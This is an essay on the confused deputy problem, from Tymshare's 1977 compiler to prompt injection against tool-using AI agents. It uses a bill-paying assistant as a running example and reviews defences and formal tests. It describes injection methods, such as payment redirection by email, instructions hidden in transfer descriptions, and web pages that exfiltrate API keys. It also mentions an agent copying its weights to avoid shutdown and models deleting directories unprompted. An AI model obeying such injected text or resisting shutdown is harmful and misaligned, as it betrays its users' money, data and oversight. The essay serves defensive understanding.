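# The confused deputy problem in AI agents, delegation and oversight

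## The billing-file accident and the ideas behind it

A confused deputy is a program that someone else leads into misusing its own authority. Norm Hardy named the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a short article about a compiler that wiped out a company's billing records because of a file name a customer had typed. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017), an introduction to one school of computer security, attributes many present-day attacks on websites, including cross-site request forgery, to the same mistake. The term now also describes AI agents, language models that read text written by strangers while holding tools, logins or the power to approve things.

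Here, a deputy is a program or model that acts for others and holds authority they may lack. The person, organisation or program it acts for is its principal. A program's authority is what it can cause, directly or through others, with the permissions it holds, so it can be wider or narrower than those permissions. Habitat Chronicles gives the example of passwords on a Unix computer. An ordinary user has no permission to change the password file, but does have permission to run a command called passwd, which can change it. The user therefore has the authority to set a new password. The command also has permission to delete the file, but the user has no authority to do so because the command's programmers gave users no way to ask for it.

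### The compiler in SYSX

The accident happened around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on computers its customers shared. The account is, in the article's words, a "nearly true story", with inessential details changed. Tymshare offered a compiler, a program that turns source code into code the machine can run. It was stored in a directory called SYSX as (SYSX)FORT. A customer who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output.

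Tymshare wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so its engineers made the compiler record statistics in another file, (SYSX)STAT. To let the compiler write there, they gave it what Hardy calls "home files license", which let a program write files in its home directory. The compiler's home directory was SYSX.

The billing information was also in SYSX, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. A customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's licence, which covered SYSX, and opened the file. The debugging output then overwrote the billing information.

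Later versions of the story tend to simplify it. In *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), Miller, Yee and Shapiro give the compiler permission to write to BILL because recording bills is part of its job. They acknowledge the change in a footnote and say the point is the same, which is true of the confusion itself. But in the original, the compiler's job didn't involve the billing file. It could write there only because somebody had given it permission to write to a whole directory when it needed only one file.

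### Nothing in the code to fix

It is hard to say which line of the compiler was wrong. The debugging code wrote its output to the file the customer had named, as intended. A check on the name that rejected files in other directories would have blocked customers who had good reasons to send output there. The programmer could not have written a rule against SYSX because the directory did not have that name yet, and someone with proper access to SYSX might have wanted debugging output there. A rule against (SYSX)BILL alone would have left the other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have had to edit the compiler every time a new one appeared.

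Hardy argues that the code was correct when its author wrote it and became wrong when the engineers added the licence. To foresee this, they would have had to check every place where the compiler wrote a file, and even then the right change was not clear. Patching the operating system didn't help either, because each new clause that let programs open some category of file created security holes in previously secure programs, and each new restriction broke working ones. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they took fourteen "ands" and "ors".

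The diagnosis is that the compiler acted for both the customer and Tymshare. The customer gave it one set of permissions by running it, and Tymshare gave it another through the licence. The programmer meant the compiler to write the statistics using Tymshare's permissions and the debugging output using the customer's, but the operating system provided no way to specify this. A request to open a file contained only a name and the kind of access wanted, and it succeeded if either set of permissions allowed it.

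Tymshare's engineers first responded by adding a system call (a request that a program can make to the operating system) for "switching hats", which let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use. The compiler would select the customer's authority before writing debugging output, so the request to open (SYSX)BILL would fail, as it should. This fixed the compiler, but some of Tymshare's applications soon turned out to need more than two authorities, and things other than files also needed protecting. Hardy reports that nobody found an obvious way to generalise the call, and that the changes spread through the system.

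### References that carry their own permission

Before opening a file, an operating system must establish which file to open and what right permits it. Designation means saying which object an operation applies to, for instance by giving a file name. At Tymshare the designation came from the customer and the right came from the licence, and the operating system combined the two only when it checked access. Miller and colleagues call this kind of authority ambient, meaning that it applies automatically when a program names an object, without the program specifying which permission it is using. They compare it to a door with no key that opens by itself if it deems the person approaching worthy.

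Most systems control access with access-control lists, which are attached to objects and specify who may do what to them. Hardy leaves it as an exercise for the reader to show that such lists do not solve the problem. Suppose (SYSX)BILL has its own list and the compiler is not on it. The billing information is now safe. But the compiler must be on the list for (SYSX)STAT to record statistics, so a customer can name (SYSX)STAT as the debugging file and destroy the statistics instead. The list cannot allow the compiler to write statistics to the file but stop it from writing debugging output there, because the compiler makes both writes and the list does not record what a write is for.

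The remedy is to combine designation and permission in a capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and permits its use. In the repaired design, Tymshare gives the compiler a capability to the statistics file, and the customer who runs the compiler supplies another for the debugging output's destination. The compiler uses the first to write statistics and the second to write debugging output. It never handles a file name, so the operating system has no name to look up and no list to consult. A customer who cannot write to (SYSX)BILL has no capability to it to give the compiler, and typing the file's name does not provide one.

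A capability can serve as evidence of permission because it is unforgeable, whereas anyone can type any file name. A program gets a capability only by creating the object, by starting with a reference to it, or by receiving the reference from another program that already has it. Habitat Chronicles describes how this would work in a word processor. Today, when a user picks a document from a menu, the operating system gives the word processor the document's name, and the program can then open that file or any other file the user could open. Under capability rules, the operating system would open the document itself and pass the program a reference to that one file, with no change in what the user clicks.

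Miller and colleagues argue that access-control lists and capabilities differ in how permissions change over time and in how a program refers to a file. They use the name "Equivalence Myth" for the common objection that the difference is only bookkeeping. The objection relies on a table with a row for each program and a column for each file, where each cell says what that program may do to that file. An access-control list is one column and a program's collection of capabilities is one row, so the two seem to hold the same information. Miller and colleagues reply that the table is a snapshot and leaves out both differences. A program that relies on lists must get a file's name from somewhere, and that name carries no permission, whereas a capability can be both the reference and the permission.

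Their paper then separates two properties. The first is the absence of ambient authority, which means a program must select the authority it uses. A ring of labelled keys has this property, and a compiler with one key from Tymshare and another from the customer could keep them apart. But it could still go wrong, for instance by trying every key until one fits. The second, stronger property is that nothing can designate an object without also conveying the authority to use it. This rules out the Tymshare accident, in which one party supplies the name and another the permission. Miller and colleagues rate systems with neither property as dangerous, systems with only the first as better, and systems with both as best. They do not claim that capabilities make confusion impossible, since no security model stops people from writing bad programs.

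Capabilities also make it easier to follow the principle of least privilege, under which every part of a system should work with the smallest set of privileges its task requires. Miller and colleagues take the principle from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Tymshare's licence for a whole directory broke it. With capabilities, the way to follow it is attenuation, which means passing on a weaker version of an authority. A program that can reach an entire file system can pass on a reference to a single file, or a reference that allows reading but not writing. It can also pass on a go-between that it can later switch off to take the access back.

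Least privilege is different from preventing confusion, though the two are easily mistaken for each other because both reduce the damage. In the access-list exercise, a compiler that can write only to (SYSX)STAT has exactly the permission its job needs, but a customer can still trick it into ruining that file.

Hardy went on to help build KeyKOS, an operating system in which programs reached everything through capabilities. He was a senior architect at Key Logic, the firm behind it, and had feared that the references would take up most of the storage. Instead, the article reports, they replaced so many separate mechanisms that Key Logic's capability systems were usually smaller than comparable systems built on access lists. It also says that they ran fast, but gives no measurements for either claim. As of 2017, according to Habitat Chronicles, every mainstream operating system still relied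 on access-control lists. So when developers began to connect language models to files, mail and bank accounts, they mostly connected them to systems where authority is ambient.

### An assistant that pays the bills

A language model takes in text and produces more text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as such a model paired with tools that read or change things in the outside world on a user's behalf. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer's guide for the Claude models, explains that the software around the model runs these tools. The software first sends the model the user's message and a description of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request naming a tool and its arguments, such as a payment tool with an amount and an account number. The software runs the operation,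 adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model stops making tool calls, usually because it has written a final answer.

A model receives all its input as a single stream of text, which includes the developer's instructions, the user's request, every web page or email a tool has fetched, and the model's own earlier reasoning. Even tool descriptions become text in the prompt, as Anthropic's *Define tools* explains. Markers divide the stream into roles. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), the marker for tool results is supposed to identify outside content that the model should use but never obey. Whether the model respects that marker depends on its training. Nothing in the model's design forces it to, because underneath "there is only ever 'next token'", as David C writes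 for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A prompt injection attack exploits this with text from an untrusted source that the model treats as an instruction.

Suppose an assistant can read Ana's mail and pay her bills. Such products exist; Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) describes AI that can pay bills and move money for its users. Ana asks the assistant to pay this month's electricity bill. The assistant searches her mail and finds the bill, for 84 euros, with the electricity company's account number. It also finds a message from a stranger saying that electricity payments should now go to a different account. The model writes a tool call to pay 84 euros to the stranger's account. The software submits it with Ana's bank login, and the bank sends the money because the login is valid.

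In October 2026 the email-security company Sublime Security reported that criminals running an invoice-fraud campaign had added prompt injection aimed at email AI agents. An attacker may not need to send email at all. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test in which they put an injection into the description field of a two-cent bank transfer. When the recipient asked the bank's assistant for an overview of recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could then deliver a convincing phishing message. Vissers and Van hamme work for a company that sells protection against such attacks, but the attack is simple enough to follow from their description.

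The parts of Ana's case line up with the Tymshare accident like this:

| Part | Tymshare | Ana's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy | The compiler | The model, with the software that runs its tool calls |
| Principals | Tymshare and the customer running the compiler | Ana |
| Authority misused | A licence to write anywhere in SYSX | A login that can pay any account |
| Designation | The file name (SYSX)BILL | The stranger's account number |
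| Source of the designation | The customer | A stranger whose mail the model read |
| Check that passed | Does the compiler have a licence for SYSX? | Is this Ana's login? |
| Damage | The billing information | 84 euros |

In both columns, one party supplies the designation and another supplies the authority, and the final check covers only the authority. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes the general pattern in agents as merging two decisions that security engineers normally keep separate, choosing an action and authorising it. A stranger who can influence the model's choice doesn't have to get past the bank's check, because the login authorises whatever the model chooses.

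The comparison is imperfect because Tymshare's customer was one of the compiler's two principals and was entitled to name an output file, whereas the stranger is not a principal and is only entitled to give the assistant text to read. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes a case closer to the original. It defines the confused deputy more narrowly, as an agent that uses its own, higher permissions to fetch something that an authenticated user requests but is not allowed to have. In its example, an employee asks to see everyone's salaries and gets them from an agent with access to the personnel database. Ana differs from that employee because she is entitled to pay anyone she likes.

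*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists other differences from the operating-system case. In an agent system, authority may pass through a chain of people, programs and services. The hostile request arrives inside a document or an email, whereas Tymshare's customer made an explicit request to the compiler. The deputy's decision is also probabilistic and depends on the wording of its prompt. The compiler would have overwritten (SYSX)BILL every time, but Ana's assistant may ignore the stranger's line and later follow a reworded version, which makes the flaw harder to find by testing.

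The trouble with checking names carries over almost unchanged. The obvious rule, never to take an account number from an email, would block the payment Ana wants, because the electricity company's own account number is in an email and she asked the assistant to handle the bill so that she would not have to copy the number out. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a paper on limiting what agents do, gives a nearly identical example in which a user asks an agent to pay the electricity bill described in a file. The account number and the amount (156.90 euros) both come from the file, and the right verdict is to allow the payment. Ma and colleagues call such requests "param-open", meaning that the user specifies the action and leaves the details to be read from content, and they count them among the typical uses of agents. Forbidding them would protect Ana but make the assistant much less useful to her, just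 as a ban on files in other directories would have made the compiler much less useful to Tymshare's customers.

The capability remedy could also be applied to Ana's payments. Her bank could keep a list of payees she has approved, and the payment tool could accept only a reference to one of them, never a typed account number. The stranger's line would then be like the name (SYSX)BILL in the repaired compiler, a string of characters with no permission attached. This works well for a company she has paid before. For a new one, somebody has to turn an account number in an email into an approved payee, and if the assistant can do that by itself, the stranger's line could again lead to a payment. The assistant also has to choose which reference to use. In the compiler, a programmer settled that choice once, in code, by sending statistics through one capability and debugging output through the other.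 Ana's assistant might hold references to her electricity company, her landlord and her brother, and the model would choose among them for each payment, after reading her mail.

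## How to tell whether a failure is a confused deputy

An agent can send money to the wrong account because a stranger's email redirected it, because it misread a digit, or because its user typed the wrong name. Only the first is a confused deputy, and a remedy for it may not help with the other two. Having too much access doesn't by itself make an agent a confused deputy either. Mark Miller, replying to Nicol (2026) in *Permity*, a thread on a mailing list for capability researchers, called the confused deputy one of many bugs in which a participant gets more authority than anyone intended.

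In *On Access Control, Capabilities, Their Equivalence, and Confused Deputy Attacks* (2016), Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave what they believed to be the first formal definition of a program free from confused deputy attacks. They wrote it for ordinary programs, and it must be extended somewhat to cover AI agents.

### A test with two clauses

The definition applies to a small programming language. A program is a series of blocks, each running with the authority of one principal. Every memory location has an owner, and a block may write to a location only if its principal ranks at least as high as the owner. One block belongs to the adversary, who may fill it with any code, but it runs with only the adversary's authority. The protected locations are the ones the adversary wants to overwrite.

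The program is free of confused deputy attacks if, for every protected location, the adversary either cannot affect what ends up there or could have put the same thing there directly. In symbols, let E[c](r) be the final contents of location r when the adversary's block contains the code c. Let A[c](r) be the final contents of r when the adversary's code runs alone, from the same starting memory. Then for every c and every protected r, at least one of these must hold:

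1. E[c′](r) = E[c](r) for every c′ (no adversary control)
2. A[c″](r) = E[c](r) for some c″ (direct adversary write)

The test considers only runs that finish, and a location passes if either clause holds. When the first holds, there is no attack on that location, and when the second holds, the adversary doesn't need a deputy. Different locations can pass by different clauses.

The test compares the results of different runs and ignores what the deputy thought it was doing. Karp (2026), in *Confused deputy*, asked the researchers whether anyone had proved that capability systems rule out the attack. Miller replied with the related point that the attack, "despite the name, has nothing to do with confusing the deputy". This makes the test easier to apply to an agent, because nobody has to settle whether the model believed the stranger's email, only whether a different email would have led to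 a different payment.

### The compiler, the value attack and the branch

In the simplest version of the compiler attack, the customer ranks lowest and the compiler highest. The customer puts a source program in one location and a reference to an output file in another. The compiler reads both and writes the compiled program to that file. If the file is protected, the customer can still control its contents, because different source programs leave different results there, none of which the customer could have written directly. Both clauses fail, and an access-control check doesn't help, because the compiler ranks high enough to write to the file.

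Rajani and colleagues model capabilities as a rule that stops a block from obtaining a write reference that its principal may not use. Under this rule, the customer's block halts as soon as it tries to form a reference to the protected file. The customer can pass on only references to files it could have overwritten anyway, so the second clause holds and the attack is no longer possible.

Capabilities do not stop what the paper calls a value attack. The deputy's own code contains the reference to the protected location, and the deputy copies a value into it from another location that the adversary can write to. The protected location ends up holding whatever the adversary wrote, whether 41 or 42. The adversary cannot write to the protected location directly, so both clauses fail again. But no block has broken the capability rule, since the deputy is entitled to its reference, which the adversary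 never touches. The paper compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker gets a web server to pass harmful input to a database that the attacker can't reach.

An adversary can have influence while supplying even less. Suppose the deputy reads a true-or-false value the adversary has set, then writes 41 to the protected location if it is true and 42 if it is false. The deputy's code contains both numbers and the reference to the location. The adversary only decides which number the deputy writes, and that is enough to fail the test.

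Rajani and colleagues call the designation explicit when the deputy gets the reference from the adversary, as in the compiler attack. They call it implicit when the deputy already has the reference and the adversary influences what the deputy writes with it, as in the value attack and the branch. Capabilities stop only attacks by explicit designation.

Not everyone would call the implicit cases confused deputies. In the 2026 thread, Karp defined a confused deputy as one that uses its permissions on a resource "designated by somebody else", which fits the compiler but not a deputy whose own code picks the location. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since the value attack does the same damage whatever it is called. But it explains how one researcher can say that capabilities prevent confused deputies and another can prove that they don't.

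Even in a capability system, a client can name a resource without having permission to use it. William Leslie answered Karp's question by pointing out that a deputy can put its capabilities in a lookup table and let the client choose one. The client then sends a label that carries no permission, and the deputy supplies the permission, as in the arrangement that failed at Tymshare.

### What it takes to stop all of them

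Rajani and colleagues found conditions under which capabilities prevent every attack in their language. Except in blocks that the designer has exempted, no code running beyond the adversary's authority may contain a reference to a protected location that the adversary can't write to. The starting memory may not contain such a reference either, because a deputy could read it from there and use it to write the adversary's data.

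The deputy could get a dangerous reference only from its own code, its memory or the adversary. The two conditions rule out its code and memory, and the capability rule stops the adversary from passing one. So nothing writes to those locations, and the first clause holds for all of them. But a deputy usually exists to write to things its clients can't, so the restrictions, in the paper's words, "render the language useless for almost all practical purposes". In the 2026 thread, Miller gave a looser version, that a deputy is safe if it uses only capabilities for designation. Even this is strict enough that many normal deputies fail it. Miller thought most of those are safe anyway, but this argument can't prove it.

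The alternative is to track provenance, or which sources influenced each value. In the paper's lower-overhead version, the system labels each value according to its lowest-ranked source. Before a write to a protected location, it checks the labels on the contents and the reference, and refuses if either ranks below the location's owner. This stops the value attack, because 42 carries the adversary's label, but it misses the branch attack, because both 41 and 42 come from the deputy's own code there.

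Full provenance tracking closes that gap by also labelling the program's current position. When the program enters a branch, the system lowers this label to match the label of the branch's condition, and it restores the old label when the branch ends. If the adversary influenced the condition, a write inside the branch fails the check, even if the value being written is clean. Rajani and colleagues prove that this prevents every confused deputy attack in their language, with no restrictions on the code or the starting memory.

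| Attack | Access-control check | Capabilities | Tracking copied values | Full tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer names the compiler's output file | Succeeds | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Adversary supplies the value | Succeeds | Succeeds | Stopped | Stopped |
| Adversary tips a branch | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Stopped |
| Deputy finds the reference in memory and writes the adversary's value | Succeeds | Succeeds | Stopped | Stopped |

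Full tracking has more runtime overhead, and it also halts some harmless programs. It enforces a stricter property, information-flow integrity, under which low-ranked data may not influence a protected location. The confused deputy test checks only what the adversary's code can change. If a program copies an old low-ranked file into a protected location and no adversary takes part, the program passes the test, but full tracking would block the write.

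A language model is also much harder to track than a program with visible branches. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* lists identifying which inputs led a model to an action as an open problem in interpretability, so provenance systems for agents mostly have to label data outside the model.

### Influence the deputy accepts on purpose

Many deputies are supposed to let outsiders influence protected resources. If the compiler charges by the size of the source file, a customer can change the bill by submitting a longer program. The customer can't write to the billing file directly, so every bill would count as an attack under the test as stated so far.

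Rajani and colleagues handle this by letting a designer mark a block as endorsed, meaning that its principal is willing to act on someone else's behalf there. The revised test applies the two clauses only to unbroken runs of unendorsed blocks. In their full compiler example, one block writes the compiled program to the file the customer chose, and a later, endorsed block computes the bill and writes it to the billing file. The endorsed block no longer counts against the program, but the program still fails the test, correctly, because of the output file.

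The definition assumes that the endorsement is sound. If a crafted source file could make the billing function produce a bill of zero, the revised test would miss the attack, because it no longer covers that block. A person or monitor that approves an agent's actions is also an endorser in this sense, and a careless approval hides an attack in the same way.

Some practitioners had reached a similar exception without the mathematics. Karp (2019) proposed a quick test in *Testing for a confused deputy vulnerability*, and in the thread that followed, Leslie listed four conditions for such a vulnerability: (1) someone designates a protected resource in a request to a service, (2) the service performs an operation on that resource, (3) the person could not have performed the operation directly, and (4) the request was not meant to provide limited access to the resource. The Unix command for changing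 a password meets the first three conditions but not the fourth, so it does not count as a vulnerability.

That fourth condition depends on somebody knowing what the deputy is for. In the same thread, Kevin Reid discussed a teacher in a virtual classroom who silences one student because another has lied about them. Reid accepted that the teacher was a confused deputy in the ordinary human sense. But calling this a formally specifiable bug would require a specification of the teacher's job, and none can exist because the job calls for judgement. People more often give agents jobs that call for judgement, like the teacher's, than jobs like the compiler's.

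### Ana's payment under the test

In Ana's case, the protected location is the payment order at her bank, and the adversary is the stranger, whose only authority is to send her mail. If the assistant obeys the message about the new account, 84 euros go to whichever account number the stranger put in it, so the stranger controls the payment order. The stranger could not have created any order on Ana's account without the assistant. Both clauses fail, so this is a confused deputy attack.

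More exactly, it is a value attack. The assistant acts through its login to the bank's payment service, which it holds legitimately and did not get from the stranger. The account number names a payee, and it played the part of the file name in the comparison with Tymshare, but it passes through the payment service as data, like the 42. Replacing the login with a capability to the payment service would therefore change nothing.

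*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) measured how often GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could be led into calls of this sort. The researchers gave it 110 tasks in which the text it read contained a corrupted value, and counted the corrupted calls it proposed, including any their defence then blocked. The model proposed a corrupted call in 17 tasks. Sixteen of those came from attacks that put the instruction in one document and the value in another, which worked on about 73% of the tasks where the researchers tried them. Direct instructions, appeals to authority or urgency, and fake tool output never worked. The overall rate is weak evidence about current models, but the pattern is a reason not to test an agent only with blatant commands.

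Restricting the payment tool to approved payees changes the type of attack. An email could still persuade the model to pay Ana's landlord instead of the electricity company. This is the branch example with the two payees in place of 41 and 42. The restriction is an improvement because the money can only go to someone Ana has approved. But the amount is still a plain value, so a stranger who can't choose the payee might change 84 euros to 840.

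The test is harder to apply to the genuine bill than to the attack. The electricity company is also an outsider, its email also determines where the money goes, and it can't pay itself from Ana's account. Both clauses fail for the company, as they do for the stranger. Ana accepted the company's influence when she asked the assistant to pay the bill, and only that endorsement distinguishes the company from the stranger.

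Endorsement in the 2016 definition is too coarse to separate the two emails, because it applies to a block of code. The model is a single block that reads both, so endorsing it would allow the stranger's input as well as the company's. Ana needs a narrower endorsement, such as accepting an account number and an amount from one sender for one payment. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) has a similar rule, which requires every action to trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user. Under this rule, a user who says "follow this recipe" authorises what the recipe asks for, within the scope of that request. The paper adds a separate requirement for the data inside a call, because a call can match what the user wanted while its arguments send data somewhere it shouldn't go.

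### Two meanings of the term

Some definitions would exclude Ana's case because she is allowed to pay anyone she likes. In writing on AI agents, "confused deputy" covers both cases where the user lacks a permission that the agent has and cases where third-party text redirects an agent serving an authorised user.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* formalises the case of the user without permission. Let R be the set of pairs in which the first party may access the second. A confused deputy occurs when an agent accesses a target for an authenticated user, and

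(user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives a similar definition but also requires that the user's request cause the deputy to use the privilege. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem between agents, where one that lacks a permission asks another that has it to act. The two formal definitions are too broad if taken literally, because the password command satisfies both. They need something like Leslie's fourth condition or an endorsement.

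*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses the term for redirection by third-party text, summarizing it as "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The 2016 test doesn't distinguish the two meanings, because it covers only what an adversary can change. The adversary is the user in one case and whoever wrote the text in the other. But the remedies differ a lot. When a user lacks a permission, the agent can carry out the request with the user's permissions instead of its own, and the request fails as it should. This wouldn't help Ana, because her own permissions cover the payment to the stranger.

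Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) argue in *Silent Egress* that the ambiguity in the traditional problem is about which principal the deputy is serving, whereas in the attack they tested it "concerns what the principal intended". In their experiment, a user asked an agent to summarise a web page that contained hidden instructions to send private data, such as the user's API key (a password for software), to an outside address. With Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, the attack succeeded in about 89% of 480 runs, counting requests that the agent actually sent. That figure is for an undefended agent, with the private data in plain view in the model's context and a minimal system prompt.

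The argument seems right about what has changed. Tymshare's system call let the compiler choose between two authorities, but Ana's assistant has only one principal, so it has no such choice to make. It has to work out what she meant by "pay the electricity bill", and the stranger wrote the email to distort that interpretation.

*The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) goes further, arguing that the usual remedies, including unforgeable references, presume a deputy that can reliably tell an instruction from data. Since a language model can't, the paper concludes that a security argument should not rely on the deputy behaving correctly, and that the authority must be kept out of the deputy's reach. This overstates the case against references. A payment tool that accepts only approved payees will refuse the stranger's account number however the model interprets the email. The objection does hold for implicit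 designation, where the model already has the reference and has to use it well.

Researchers who work on capabilities disagree about redirection too. In *Is this a confused deputy?*, Karp (2025) imagined that Alice keeps a set of files and asks Bob's service which of them to update for a given word. Bob maliciously names a different file, and Alice overwrites it using her own permissions. Gernot Heiser called Bob a malicious trustee, not the cause of a confused deputy. Another participant objected that Alice had a duty to check the instructions she had asked for. Karp replied that people say the same about the compiler, and that in both cases one party names the file and another writes to it. The 2016 test supports Karp's view, since Bob changes a file that he could not have written to himself. An agent that looks something up and acts on what it finds is in much the same position as Alice.

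Mike Stay pointed out that references would only partly help Alice. If she gives Bob a reference to each file in the set, Bob can't direct her to a file outside the set. But Bob can still name the wrong file within it, and her files will stop being correct unless something checks for that.

The framework paper classifies Ana's case as indirect prompt injection, which it says occurs when an unauthenticated source causes an action that doesn't serve the user's objective. This definition fits an email with instructions to send out all the customer data, but it works less well for a changed detail in a task the user did request. In one example, a recipe site tells a shopping agent to "use payment method ending in 9876". The paper calls this a violation even though the purchase serves the user's objective. But its formal condition on sources permits any action that serves the objective, so it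 allows this purchase. A checker built on the formula could miss the change of account that Ana needs it to catch, if it registered only a payment for electricity and classified that as what she wanted.

The 2016 test has its own gap because it covers writing but not reading. Suppose an agent sends Ana's password to a stranger's server. The stranger can write anything to that server, so some code exists that would have put the same characters there. The second clause therefore holds and the leak passes the test, even though the stranger could not have known which characters to write. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves a related limit on defences. If an agent may send data to a destination that outsiders can observe, a monitor that checks only capabilities, and not the content or amount of the data, cannot prevent a leak there.

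### Errors that nobody induced

If no outsider's text affects the result, the failure is not a confused deputy. The framework paper puts such failures in separate categories. For example, an assistant asked to suggest recipes might look through the user's medical records without being told to. An agent might also copy its own weights to another server to avoid being shut down, pursuing an objective of its own. Limiting the agent's authority would help in both cases, but checking whose text it obeyed would not, because neither failure comes from obeying someone's text.

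The boundary is less clear when text influences an agent without commanding it. In another of the paper's examples, the user asks for the ingredients of a recipe, and the agent also buys a skillet because the recipe recommends a particular brand of pan. The paper calls this task drift because no outside source commanded the purchase. Under the 2016 test, it would matter whether a different recipe would have changed what the agent bought. If so, a pan maker who noticed could write recipes to exploit it. The 2016 test is more useful to someone designing an agent, since an attacker doesn't need to phrase anything as an order.

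Applying the test to a model takes more than one pair of runs because a model, unlike a program in the 2016 language, may act differently on identical input. The tester has to check whether the stranger's text makes the bad payment more likely than it is in a neutral comparison.

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) shows how misleading an attack rate can be without a control condition. In one of its controls, models read a note saying that no action was required. GPT-4.1 mini still called a tool for deleting directories in 84 of 150 trials, and GPT-4.1 nano did so in 79 of 150. The researchers logged these calls but did not execute them. The models often made up the directory, and 53 of the 84 calls named "./temp". The eight other systems tested made no such calls in 3,600 neutral trials. Someone who tested GPT-4.1 mini only under attack could easily have blamed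 the attacker for deletions that the model would have attempted anyway.

*AttriGuard* (2026) uses this kind of comparison as a defence. It checks each action an agent proposes against the actions from "shadow" runs of the same task, and a judging model allows the action if it matches. The judge's instructions define whatever the shadow agent did as safe, so an attack that also fools the shadow agent gets through. The judge is also instructed to accept actions that are merely similar. Similarity is a sensible test for the wording of a summary, but the account numbers in a bank transfer would have to match exactly.

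An agent with its own aims can still be the adversary in a confused deputy attack. If it lacks a permission and writes a message that gets another agent to use that permission, the other agent is the deputy. The test then applies with the first agent in the stranger's place.

### Questions to ask about a failure

1. Did the agent change something or disclose something? For a disclosure, ask who learned what they were not entitled to know, because the 2016 test does not cover leaks.
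2. Would the same thing have happened if the outsider's text had said something else? Run the task repeatedly with neutral text in its place. If the harmful action is just as common, nobody redirected the agent.
3. Could the outsider have caused the same change without the agent? If so, the problem is the outsider's own access.
4. Had a principal accepted this influence, and within what limits? Ana accepted an account number from her electricity company, but not from anyone who happened to write to her.
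5. Was the user entitled to cause the effect? If not, the agent should have acted with the user's permissions. If so, switching to those permissions will not help.
6. What did the outsider supply? Capabilities can keep out a name or a reference. If the outsider supplied a value, or only a reason to choose one permitted action over another, the defence has to look at where the influence came from.

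## Can a model learn whose instructions to obey?

Ana's assistant paid the stranger because the model used a line in an email to determine where to send her money. The most direct remedy is to change the model so that it follows Ana's instructions and treats everything else only as information. Developers try to do this by marking untrusted text, training the model to rank instructions by source, and running a detector for injected text.

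### Marking, ranking and detecting

Marking changes only the model's input. The software around the model labels untrusted text, and the developer's instructions explain the label. In the simplest version, that text sits between two tags and the instructions say to obey nothing between them. Spotlighting, a method from Microsoft researchers, includes a stronger version that puts a special character between the words of the untrusted text, so an attacker can't escape the marking by typing a closing tag. A related method called prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, in case the model is no longer following it. These methods are easy to add and need no retraining, but they only work if the model follows the label or the reminder.

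OpenAI uses the term "instruction hierarchy" for a ranking in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and text from a tool should not be able to redirect the agent at all. To teach such a ranking, developers train the model on conversations where lower-ranked text conflicts with higher-ranked text, and reward responses that follow the higher-ranked text. Two research systems, StruQ and Meta SecAlign, similarly train models further on examples that contain injected instructions. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so the model is less inclined to obey the wrong part of the input even if the input looks the same as before.

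Detection adds a separate system that inspects the deputy's inputs or outputs, without changing the deputy's training. Many detectors are small language models trained to distinguish ordinary text from known attacks. If a detector flags an attack, the software withholds the text or replaces the answer with a refusal. Another design, Data Sentinel, prompts a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the suspect text. If the model fails to repeat the key, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead.

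These methods mainly target instructions, and the stranger's email doesn't have to contain any. It could just state that "Electricity payments now go to this account", as a real company might after changing banks. A model that never follows instructions in emails could still take a false account number from one. Marking Ana's mail as data doesn't help much either, because she asked the assistant to take the account number from that data. A detector that blocked every notice of a new account would also block the genuine ones. So even a model that ranked instructions perfectly would leave Ana exposed to the value attack described earlier.

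### The argument that models are inherently confusable

David C of the National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that these methods may never fully work, drawing a comparison with SQL injection. Programmers can stop a website visitor's text from running as a database command by using parameterised queries. These send the command and the text to the database separately, so the database engine never treats the text as a command, whatever it contains. A language model only predicts the next token and has no equivalent separation between instructions and data. Marking, training and detection all try to add that separation to a technology that lacks it.

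David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. A programmer can fix a compiler like Tymshare's, but an agent's designer has to assume that someone will sometimes fool the model, and should limit the damage this can do. The worst case to plan for is an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools. If a system's owners can't tolerate the remaining risk, the system may be a bad use for a language model.

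The premise is correct, so nobody can offer assurance by pointing to a component of a language model that keeps email from acting as an instruction, as a database engineer can with a parameterised query. But this doesn't mean models must fail often. They have no built-in component for English grammar either, and they rarely make grammatical mistakes. David C writes only that there is "a good chance" prompt injection will never be properly mitigated in the way SQL injection was.

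A hard boundary would also interfere with some legitimate uses. A parameterised query works because the programmer knows in advance which text is the command. But Ana might tell her assistant to follow the instructions in her landlord's email, and then the assistant should treat the email's text as commands.

The analogy with grammar is imperfect because attackers search for text that will make a model obey them, while nobody searches for sentences that will make it write ungrammatically. How well training can teach a model whose instructions to obey is therefore an empirical question, and the results of any experiment depend on how hard its attackers tried.

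### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

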